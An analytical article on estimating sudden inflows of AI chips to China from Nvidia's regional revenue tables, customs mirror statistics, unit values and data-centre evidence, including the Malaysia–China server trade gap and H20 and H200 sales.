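# Detecting a sudden inflow of AI chips to China from trade data, company filings and model releases

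## What a compute influx is and how chips reach China

In November 2026 Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200 AI chips from the American company Nvidia were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into mainland China. According to the story, which AsiaOne ran as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Chinese technology companies badly wanted the chips, but the government did not want to rely more on American technology.

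If Beijing said yes, the result would be a compute influx, which is a large rise in the computing power (compute) available to a restricted state, relative to what it already has. A restricted state is a country that export controls prevent from freely buying the most advanced AI chips, which in practice here means China. The United States has tightened those controls in steps since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes their purpose as limiting Chinese companies' ability to get the compute they need for frontier AI models, military and civilian. Nobody publishes an inventory of the chips that still get through, so outside analysts have to infer it from company accounts, customs records, court cases, buildings and the AI models that Chinese developers release.

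### Measuring an influx

No agreed threshold separates an influx from ordinary growth. The obvious way to judge a flow (the compute a country adds over a period) is to compare it with the stock (the compute it holds at a given date). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every chip by every route and estimates China's stock at roughly 2.8 million units, defined below. The chips in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to that stock. Sources also told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. Each of those purchases would add well under one per cent.

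The size a delivery must reach to stand out grows each year, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a delivery of a given size makes up about a sixth as large a share of worldwide sales two years later. Chips also wear out. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts their typical life at three to six years but does not model retirements. ChinaTalk does not deduct burned-out chips either, so both counts are probably a little high for the older generations.

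A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power because chips differ so much in speed, so analysts convert the count to H100-equivalents (H100e). The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, which dominated the company's AI sales in 2023 and 2024. Analysts divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, although it has more memory (141 gigabytes against 80). A B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

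The largest alleged smuggling scheme in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) involved about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e. If the other 40,000 chips were H100s or H200s, which count as 1 each, the total is 140,000 H100e, close to Epoch's figure of about 141,000. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers also purchased nearly 1.5 million H20s, but these come to only 224,000 H100e because Nvidia slowed the chip down to satisfy the export rules.

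The unit measures only arithmetic speed. The H20 is rated at just 0.15, but it kept a very fast connection to its memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model), and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. For Chinese chips, even the arithmetic speed is uncertain. You et al. found published speeds for one Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, that ranged from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a chip's actual speed can fall short of its published one.

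### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, has repeatedly changed what Chinese buyers can legally obtain.

- **October 2022.** BIS restricted chips according to their arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of their links to other chips. The rule caught the A100, Nvidia's flagship since 2020. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower links.
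- **October 2023.** BIS barred the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, and began shipping it in February 2024.
- **April 2025.** On 9 April the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. Washington lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports itself.
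- **December 2025.** On 8 December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as a legal analysis on JD Supra recounts.
- **January 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into force on 15 January. For chips up to about the H200's level, case-by-case review replaced a presumption of denial. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.
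- **November 2026.** Since 19 November exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that supplies significant compute to companies with Chinese headquarters.

Since July 2025, then, a legal influx has needed permission from two governments, and Beijing has been the more reluctant of the two.

The dates also make a chip's model name a rough guide to whether it reached China lawfully. An H800 in a Chinese data centre could have arrived lawfully between late 2022 and October 2023, but an H100 could not. Gregory Allen applied this test to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek said it had trained its models on H800s alone, but admitting to using H100s would have meant confessing to a breach of US law, so its statement is weak evidence of which chips it used. The January 2026 rule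 made the test even less reliable, because an H200 in China may now be licensed or smuggled.

### Five channels

Legal imports of AI chips leave the fullest record. The seller books revenue, the exporting country records an export and Chinese customs officers record an import. Nvidia has supplied most of these chips, and AMD has supplied far fewer.

Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. A company outside China orders servers as if for its own use and then passes them on, which is called diversion. The goods often travel through a third country, which is called transshipment. Many of the smuggled chips may well appear in Chinese customs data. Lawyers told the Financial Times, in a report reposted as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China as long as someone pays the border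 tariffs. The smuggler breaks American law and has to deceive the exporting side, but has much less to fear from declaring the goods on arrival. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises trade figures that are consistent with this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chips produced in China leave no customs entry as finished products, though their imported memory and other parts may. Huawei is by far the largest domestic producer. Evidence of domestic production comes from analysts' shipment estimates, company reports and, increasingly, the prospectuses of smaller chipmakers planning to go public.

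A Chinese designer can also have its chips made abroad. It orders through a front company, and a foreign foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) produces the silicon without knowing the real customer. The chip then crosses the border as a bare die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and customs records don't show that the dies are meant for AI processors. Once packaged in China, the chip looks domestic. According to You and colleagues, Huawei relied on dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, until controls tightened. This may explain why estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ so widely. The US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 Ascend chips, while You and colleagues' best estimate is about 800,000, and they suggest that the official number may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Under American rules, an advanced chip from a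 designer without approved status is now presumed to be a controlled data-centre chip, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption.

With rented compute, the chips never enter China. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, buys the chips and a Chinese developer uses them over a network, so they appear in Malaysian import records but not in Chinese ones. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated an existing rule that companies headquartered in China need a licence to have advanced chips delivered to them abroad. Renting the chips from someone else was still generally permitted as of April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Rented compute is the largest source in ChinaTalk's median estimate, but it is also the source whose estimate the author trusts least.

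### From order to model

When a Chinese internet company orders a licensed H200, the first public trace is likely to appear in Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which analysts divide by price to estimate the number of chips sold. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s. At the $10,000 to $13,000 per chip that You and colleagues assume for that year, that is roughly 350,000 to 460,000 chips, or about 53,000 to 69,000 H100e. Analysts can also use company forecasts. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast of 17 November 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre compute in China for the following quarter, so the company was not counting on Beijing to allow imports soon.

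Next the chip crosses a border, and customs officers record it under an HS code, the international number for a type of good. The January 2026 rule covers only exports from the United States and requires the testing to take place there, so a licensed H200 should appear in American export records even if a factory in Asia assembled it. The payment and export entry for a smuggled H200 would appear under whichever country the buyer declared.

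Chips must also be housed in data centres, and these projects invite bids and apply for approvals. Listed companies disclose large purchases too. These documents often appear before the hardware arrives, so they are useful as early signals but unreliable for counting chips. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts, although the US government had not granted the necessary licences. The plans strongly suggest that the firms expected to find a supplier, but they are poor evidence that 115,000 chips arrived.

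A data centre is harder to hide than the chips inside it because it needs land, cooling and a power connection, and satellites can photograph it. Chips need the same amount of electricity however they got there, so smuggled and domestic chips can be detected from a data centre as readily as legal imports. In the United States, Epoch AI combined satellite data with Amazon's statements to estimate the number of chips at two large campuses. In China, it estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A finished hall may stand empty for months, so its completion date is an unreliable guide to when chips arrived.

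The last trace is a model trained on the chips. If the developer publishes enough about it, analysts can estimate its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and from that how many chips were needed and for how many weeks. This evidence arrives late, and only if the developer chooses to release something. It is also the only trace that shows the chips were used for the work the export controls are meant to prevent.

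### Possession, access and use

Financial data and customs entries are evidence of possession, meaning which chips Chinese companies hold. Developers care about access, meaning which chips they can run jobs on, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership, with the caveat that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A developer that rents compute has access to chips it does not possess. The 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong already count as being in China under US export rules, which treat Hong Kong as part of China, but mainland data centres cannot run anything on them.

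Use is narrower still than access, because a chip that a developer can access may be idle, broken or doing work other than training. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. It also argues that delays over long network links probably rule out large-scale training on rented chips abroad. That argument looks weak, because the heavy traffic in a training run flows between chips inside the data centre, and the engineers' distance from them matters little. Restrictions on sending Chinese data overseas, which a reader raised in reply, are a more likely obstacle. Policy can also affect how chips are used. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to keep their H200s for training and run inference on Chinese processors. A given number of imported chips would then contribute more to new models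 than if they were split between both jobs.

Estimates of "China's compute" can therefore differ a good deal without contradicting each other. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which it describes as roughly a third of the Chinese total. That implies a total of about two million. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million includes about a million that it attributes to rented chips. Without those, the two totals are about 10% apart.

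## Nvidia's regional revenue figures

Nvidia's accounts are the best public record of legal chip sales to China, but their table of revenue by region has caused a lot of confusion.

Nvidia publishes its results about a month after each quarter ends. The press release gives revenue in total and by product line. The regional table is in the notes to the quarterly (10-Q) or annual (10-K) report that Nvidia files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A sale on the first day of a quarter therefore appears in the table about four months later. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

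The table covers everything Nvidia sells, and Nvidia does not break down each region's revenue by product. Data-centre products made up 90% of total revenue in fiscal 2026, but the share is probably lower in China because the export controls restrict AI chips much more than gaming hardware.

### Three places to put a sale

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia. The sale counts as Singapore revenue if it is classified by billing location, which is where the invoice goes. It counts as Malaysia revenue if it is classified by shipping location, or as Taiwan revenue if Nvidia first sends the chips to a server factory there. It counts as China revenue if it is classified by the customer's headquarters. All three classifications are correct, but an analyst can't determine from any of them who ends up using the chips.

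Nvidia's customers are also often middlemen. *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for fiscal 2026, separates direct customers, such as server makers and distributors, from the indirect customers who buy through them. Taiwanese companies, many of them server makers, accounted for $42.3 billion of revenue that year. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from them was for end customers in the United States and Europe. If nearly all of the $42.3 billion was data-centre revenue, about $10 billion came from products for end customers elsewhere, which is half as much as Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers. Most of that was presumably ordinary demand from the rest of Asia and the Middle East, but it could also include servers diverted to China.

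### The Singapore figures

In 2024 Singapore unexpectedly became Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue. Customers with a billing address there accounted for 18% of fiscal 2025 revenue, or about $24 billion, according to NBC Miami's *Nvidia's unofficial exports to China face scrutiny after arrest of silicon smugglers* (2025). At about $28,000 each, roughly the price You et al. assume for that year, $24 billion would buy some 850,000 H100s, far more than Singapore's own data centres were thought to be using.

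The timing also looked suspicious, though it is weaker evidence than it seems. Large-scale billing through Singapore began in late 2022, just after the first controls, as the pseudonymous blogger kakashiii111 points out in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*. Then in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that many people thought it should not have had the chips to train. But the billing also began around the time ChatGPT came out, and Nvidia's sales soared almost everywhere after that.

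Nvidia said in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products are almost always shipped elsewhere. By shipping location, Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue, about $473 million. This rules out the simplest smuggling explanation, that $24 billion of chips arrived in Singapore and were then sent on to China. The $473 million would have bought at most about 17,000 H100s.

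Nvidia's report doesn't show where the other $23 billion of goods went. Within days of its publication, Singapore detained three people and charged them with misrepresenting the final destination of servers from the American companies Dell and Super Micro. A minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia, which might not have been their final destination. Nvidia could bill a sale like that in Singapore without shipping anything there, so a low figure for shipments to Singapore is about as likely with this kind of diversion as without it.

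Revenue billed to Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia then offered a stronger argument than before, saying that 99% of the "controlled data center compute revenue" billed there came from US-based customers (Gordon 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). This makes it hard to believe that Chinese front companies were buying directly from Nvidia on a large scale. But Dell and Super Micro are US-based customers, so if "US-based" described Nvidia's direct customers, the 99% would include the servers in the Singapore case.

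kakashiii111 noticed something else odd. If nearly all of the $9 billion billed to Singapore in the quarter to April 2025 came from American customers, then the American share of revenue should have been about 68%, when Nvidia's table implied 47%. There was no contradiction, because the table went by billing address. Six months later Nvidia did move such sales into the American total, and the blogger called it an accounting trick.

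### The switch to headquarters

Since its November 2025 report on the quarter to October, Nvidia has assigned revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. It also recalculated earlier years. Total revenue for fiscal 2025 stayed at $130.5 billion, but the US figure rose from $61.3 billion to $77.5 billion, and Singapore no longer has its own row. The remaining rows are the United States, Taiwan, China (including Hong Kong) and "Other". "Other" came to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025, so at least $19 billion of the revenue billed to Singapore must have come from customers with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China.

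Working from Nvidia's older figures, You et al. put China at about 13% of the company's 2024 revenue, or about $17 billion. Counted by customers' headquarters, China's share is 19%, or $25.0 billion. The older figures had attributed roughly $8 billion of purchases by Chinese companies to other countries.

The American total rose by only about $16 billion, so unless foreign companies had been billing large sums in the United States, American customers can explain no more than about two thirds of Singapore's $24 billion. That is compatible with the narrower 99% figure, which covered a later quarter and only chips under export control.

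The new basis is mostly an improvement for measuring Chinese compute, because a Chinese internet company's order through a foreign subsidiary now counts as Chinese. But it makes smuggling harder to spot. A reseller headquartered in Singapore or Malaysia now falls under "Other", together with Europe, Japan and the Gulf, so an analyst can no longer see revenue growing in one suspicious country. The old table wasn't very good for detecting smuggling either. At 2024 H100 prices, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would come to about $19 billion, spread over three years and several countries. That is easy to miss when it makes up only some 6% of Nvidia's compute revenue over fiscal 2024 to 2026.

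The switch can also mislead people who download ready-made data. opencapital.sh's *United States — Revenue* lists the four quarters of fiscal 2024 as $2.4 billion, $6.0 billion, $6.3 billion and $16.8 billion, which add up to $31.5 billion, Nvidia's recalculated total by headquarters. The site most likely took the first three quarters from the old filings and subtracted them from the recalculated total to get the fourth. If so, the near-tripling in the fourth quarter is mostly due to the change of definition. A revenue series for China compiled the same way would show a false influx.

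### What the accounts revealed about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, so H20 revenue was a fairly direct measure of what China was buying. After the US government imposed a licence requirement on H20 exports to China in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. At $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, $8 billion is 600,000 to 800,000 H20s, or very roughly 100,000 H100e in three months. Outsiders had not expected a loss this large. In March, analysts at the bank Mizuho thought a complete ban would cost Nvidia $4 billion to $5 billion over the whole fiscal year.

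The $4.5 billion charge also gives an idea of how large an influx could have followed had the rules changed back, because the chips and parts behind it could then have gone to China. The charge is at cost, but a later transaction suggests how to convert it into sales. Nvidia (2025) sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and recovered $180 million that it had previously written off, which implies a cost of about 28 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $4.5 billion of cost corresponds to about $16 billion of sales, or 1.2 to 1.6 million chips. For comparison, ChinaTalk estimates that China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s in total. The conversion is crude, partly because some of the commitments were for parts that never became H20s.

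Washington changed its mind in July, but the influx didn't come. Nvidia sold no H20s to China-based customers in the quarter to 27 July. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales could reach as much as $5 billion the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. They did not, and Nvidia called that quarter's H20 sales "insignificant". Game Industry Library (2025), summarising the November 2025 filing, puts total sales under the new licences at about $50 million, or some 4,000 to 5,000 chips. Readers of Nvidia's accounts could therefore tell within a few months that a large legal flow had stopped and not restarted.

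Even for a chip as specialised as the H20, the product name did not always show the destination. The Standard's *AI giant Nvidia beats earnings expectations but shares fall* reported that H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July, leaving about $600 million of the previous quarter's $4.6 billion. Those remaining chips went to the customer outside China, but a reader might have counted them as sales to China.

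The billing address was an imperfect guide too. Nvidia billed only $5.5 billion to China in the quarter to April. If that included all of China's H20s, just $900 million was left for everything else. Billing to Singapore had meanwhile jumped by $3 billion, about twice the usual increase, so kakashiii111 guessed that Chinese companies had bought at least $1 billion of H20s through Singaporean subsidiaries. The next quarter's figures make this guess seem more likely right than wrong. If China's total had included all its H20s, it should have dropped to around $900 million once H20 sales there ended, but it dropped only to $2.8 billion. Either other Chinese purchases tripled or some of the H20s had been billed abroad. Other purchases may well have risen, since Nvidia was launching new graphics cards, but a tripling would be surprising.

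Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China was $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Known H20 sales to China account for less than a quarter of that. The rest must be a mix of graphics cards, networking equipment, car chips, AI chips for sites outside China, and hardware that Chinese manufacturers resell abroad. A jump of several billion dollars in this figure would therefore be a reason to look for an influx, but only weak evidence of one.

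The H200 will be harder to track than the H20 because Nvidia sells it worldwide. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the first licensed deliveries to China came in the quarter to July 2026 and made up less than 1% of $89 billion in data-centre revenue. That is under $890 million, or at most about 40,000 chips at $22,000 each. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters located in Hong Kong in November would cost at least $13 billion at that price. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion of revenue for the quarter to October, only about $8 billion above a forecast that assumed no compute sales to China, so it had probably not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to Chinese customers. The chips may still have belonged to Nvidia or to server makers based elsewhere, or Reuters' number may be too high.

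### Turning revenue into chips

You et al. start from Nvidia's data-centre revenue and keep only the "compute" part, usually 80–85%, because the rest is networking equipment. They take off 1–5% for software and cloud services. They split what is left among chip models, mostly using remarks by Nvidia's executives about which products were selling, and divide each model's revenue by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold. They assign ranges to the uncertain inputs and run the calculation many times with random draws from those ranges to get a median and an interval.

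Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2025 was about $102 billion, and You et al. attribute about 13% of it, or $13.3 billion, to the H20. At an average price of $12,200, that is about 1.1 million chips, or 160,000 H100 equivalents. Analysts cited by Reuters had estimated about a million chips and over $12 billion in revenue.

The choice of chip model affects this conversion more than anything else. The table uses the midpoints of the price ranges in You et al., and the ranges for the H20 and the H100/H200 are from 2024.

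| Chip | Assumed price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,200 | 0.15 | about 12,000 |
| H100 or H200 | $28,200 | 1 | about 35,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | about 67,000 |

A billion dollars of H200s can perform about three times as many operations per second as a billion dollars of H20s. If Chinese buyers switched from H20s to H200s, China's compute could rise sharply while Nvidia's Chinese revenue stayed flat.

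Uncertain prices also make it hard to convert revenue into chip counts. Reports of the H20's price in 2024 ranged from $10,000 to $15,000, and the same revenue implies 50% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of that revenue is for other components. Even for the A100 in early 2022, when there were far fewer Nvidia products to separate, the model's median estimate is 148,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 113,000 to 191,000. The dates are also somewhat imprecise, because You and colleagues interpolate Nvidia's fiscal quarters onto calendar quarters. A delivery concentrated in a few weeks would therefore look more spread out than it was.

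One good check on the model comes from Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. That is encouraging, but Huang's figures exclude Chinese sales, so they don't test the H20 estimate. The model also isn't fully independent of his figures, because when You and colleagues fixed a programming error in early 2026, the Hopper count rose above Huang's total, and they raised their price assumptions to bring it back down.

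### AMD, server makers and suppliers

AMD's accounts are less helpful than Nvidia's because AMD reports AI chips together with ordinary server processors. The April 2025 controls did force AMD to disclose an $800 million charge on the MI308, the AI chip it had designed for China. You et al. find it unclear whether AMD ever shipped the MI308 in large numbers, so the charge is evidence that AMD was preparing to supply China, but poor evidence that many chips arrived.

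Most Nvidia chips go into servers built by companies such as Dell and Super Micro, which are one step closer to the user than Nvidia is. A 2023 estimate attributed only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to its own servers. A server maker knows who ordered the server, but its published regional totals, like Nvidia's, could be based on the customer's billing address, shipping address or headquarters. A buyer who lies about the destination will also mislead the server maker.

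Suppliers' accounts are better for counting how many chips exist than for tracing where they went. Morgan Stanley forecast 2025 production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips from the packaging capacity that the foundry TSMC had allocated to the Amazon chip. You et al. now think Amazon deployed about 2 million. Nvidia's own orders are a leading indicator of a sort. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter (Nvidia, 2026), and secwatch.observer puts them at $390 billion one quarter later. But these orders, mainly for memory and manufacturing, serve customers worldwide. Investors learned how much Nvidia had committed to the H20 only when it had to write the commitments off.

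## Customs statistics and transshipment hubs

A smuggler who buys through a middleman can avoid appearing in Nvidia's accounts, but the servers still have to cross borders. Customs officers normally record the shipment on each side, and most governments publish monthly totals by type of goods and partner country. These totals are based on where goods are shipped rather than where they are invoiced, so they avoid the confusion over billing in Singapore. However, no type of goods in the tables corresponds to AI chips.

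### Which codes cover AI hardware

The first six digits of an HS code mean the same thing in nearly every country. Governments add their own digits after these, so an analyst comparing two countries can use only the first six. AI hardware falls mainly under four codes.

| HS code | Official scope | AI hardware | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without a screen |
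| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some cards and servers, depending on who classifies them | Adapters, controllers, some graphics cards |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator cards and boards | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips and dies | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

Nvidia puts its servers under customs code 8471.50 and its cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. But *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data website OEC, uses 8471.80 to represent servers. Two analysts' figures for "server trade" may therefore cover different goods.

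Customs codes classify components by function, not speed, so an H100 card and a cheap graphics card can both count as computer parts. The problem is even worse for bare chips. According to OEC, worldwide imports under code 8542.31 fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue roughly tripled over the same period, but AI chips were too small a part of the total to prevent the fall.

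Trade figures for bare chips also miss chips that arrive inside finished products. The United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of the world total. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that actual US chip use implies net imports of around 15% of world production.

Adding several customs codes together doesn't help much. The Federal Reserve (2026) published a monthly series of worldwide "AI-related imports" that begins at about $24 billion for January 2022. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was only about $1 billion a month at the time, so nearly all of the $24 billion must have been other equipment. The series fell by $4 billion the next month, perhaps because of the Lunar New Year. That ordinary dip is larger than the two-year discrepancy between Malaysian and Chinese records that Epoch AI attributes to possible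 smuggling.

Taiwan makes or packages most of the AI chips in question, but BACI, a widely used database of harmonised trade figures, doesn't list it separately. According to World Trade Atlas, BACI includes Taiwan in a group called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). Analysts who want Taiwan's monthly exports usually use the Taiwanese government's own figures.

### Price per item and per kilogram

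To find AI servers within a broad customs code, analysts look at unit value, the total value of the goods divided by their number or weight. An ordinary server costs roughly $5,000 to $20,000. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers that they valued at $12.2 million, or about $407,000 each. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports a seizure of 72 servers, which works out to roughly US$180,000 each (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

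Unit value works well for telling AI servers from ordinary computers, as long as the two aren't combined in the same trade figure. Suppose that in one month a country exports 1,000 AI servers at $300,000 each and 100,000 small desktop computers at $700 each, all under customs code 8471.50. AI servers make up 81% of the value, but the average price per item is only about $3,700, which looks like ordinary trade.

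Price per kilogram is more useful in this case because the cheap computers lower it by only about half, whereas they lower the price per item by 99%. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $300,000 it is worth about $2,300 per kilogram. If each desktop computer weighs two kilograms, the mixed exports average about $1,100 per kilogram, compared with $350 for the desktops alone.

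Telling restricted chips from permitted ones is harder. At the prices You et al. assume, eight H20s cost about $98,000 and eight H100s about $226,000, but a smuggler's markup or a different number of chips per server could hide much of that difference. The method also relies on the declared value and quantity, which a smuggler can falsify along with the description of the goods.

### How mirror statistics work

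One country's customs record is easier to interpret alongside its trading partner's record of the same trade. Analysts call this comparison mirror statistics.

1. Choose an HS code, a pair of countries and a period.
2. Look up the exporting country's figure. Exports normally exclude the cost of international freight and insurance, and officials assign them to the last destination they know of.
3. Look up the importing country's figure. Imports normally include freight and insurance, and officials assign them to the country of origin, where someone made the goods, even if the goods arrived from somewhere else.
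4. Take freight off the import figure and allow for goods that left in one period and arrived in the next.
5. Subtract one figure from the other, then look for reasons why they differ.

Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match exactly, even when both report honestly, so a gap alone is weak evidence of smuggling. Comparing import and export records is well suited to detecting chip smuggling because a smuggler mainly needs to deceive the exporting country's authorities, so smuggled chips should appear as Chinese imports with no matching exports elsewhere.

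### The gap between Malaysia and China

In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

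Shipping costs can't explain much of the gap. Even if freight and insurance added 10%, which is a lot for goods this valuable, they would account for about $350 million of China's figure, or 11% of the gap. Shipping delays can't explain much of it either. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so if a whole month's goods had left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024, that would explain about 5% of the gap.

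The rule about country of origin is a more serious problem. Malaysia has a large electronics industry that assembles servers. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells them to Shenzhen, Malaysia should record an export to Hong Kong, provided that is the last destination it knows of. China should record an import from Malaysia, where the servers were assembled. The full value of the servers then appears in the gap between the two countries' figures, even when both report correctly. Enough trade of this kind could explain the entire $3.2 billion.

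Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by origin and destination, so an analyst can check whether it sent about $3 billion of Malaysian-made servers to the mainland in those two years. If it did, most of the case for smuggling would disappear. The analyst would need to run the same check for Singapore and other stops on the way.

The origin rule can also keep smuggled servers out of the gap. China's records should count a server assembled in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if it came through Malaysia, so smuggled Taiwanese servers add to the gap only if somebody declared them as Malaysian. If some importers declared the true origin, their servers are missing from the $3.8 billion, and smuggling through Malaysia could exceed that figure.

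Free zones could also explain a gap of this size. In these areas, often at ports and airports, goods can wait or change planes without formally entering the country. Governments generally leave goods in simple transit out of their trade statistics, so Malaysia could have correctly omitted billions of dollars of servers. But a gap caused by free zones could still involve smuggling, because these zones would also appeal to smugglers. Malaysian officers made both of the 2026 seizures in the free zone of the country's main airport.

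The two countries may also have recorded the same goods under different product codes. If Malaysian exporters declared computer parts and Chinese importers declared complete servers, the server figures wouldn't match. Comparing the combined totals for computers and parts would catch this if the exporters chose the parts code in good faith, but it would miss goods that someone had labelled as an unrelated product.

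Freight and timing together explain no more than about a sixth of the gap, while sales through Hong Kong, transit through free zones and differences in classification could each explain most or all of it. Smuggling still seems likely to account for a substantial part of the gap, since Malaysian officers have caught people sending AI servers onward under false descriptions. But the $3.2 billion could also include many ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

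If the whole gap consisted of AI chips, the $3.2 billion would buy about 110,000 H100s at 2024 prices, or about 86,000 B200s (216,000 H100e). That is between a sixth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling through 2025. The real quantity would be smaller, because the price of a server includes other components and probably a smuggler's profit.

Mirror statistics should work better for the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong. AEI complains that United Nations figures inflate world chip trade by treating Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so that goods crossing between them count as exports. That separation helps anyone watching for an influx. If Beijing lets the chips in, Hong Kong should record about $13 billion of re-exports, and the mainland should record matching imports. The origin rule would list those imports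 under the country where the chips were made, so an analyst would have to look beyond the mainland's figures for imports from Hong Kong.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

More than a year before Juniewicz's comparison, Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI compute, spotted a warning sign about Malaysia in official figures from Taiwan, at the other end of the route. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia had reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023. Tom's Hardware put the increase over the previous year at 366%.

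TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports figures that the blogger kakashiii111 took from Taiwanese government data. Imports totaled $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. "GPU imports" was the headline writers' interpretation (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The data category is computer systems, which covers many things besides GPUs, though it is hard to think of ordinary computers that would produce growth like this.

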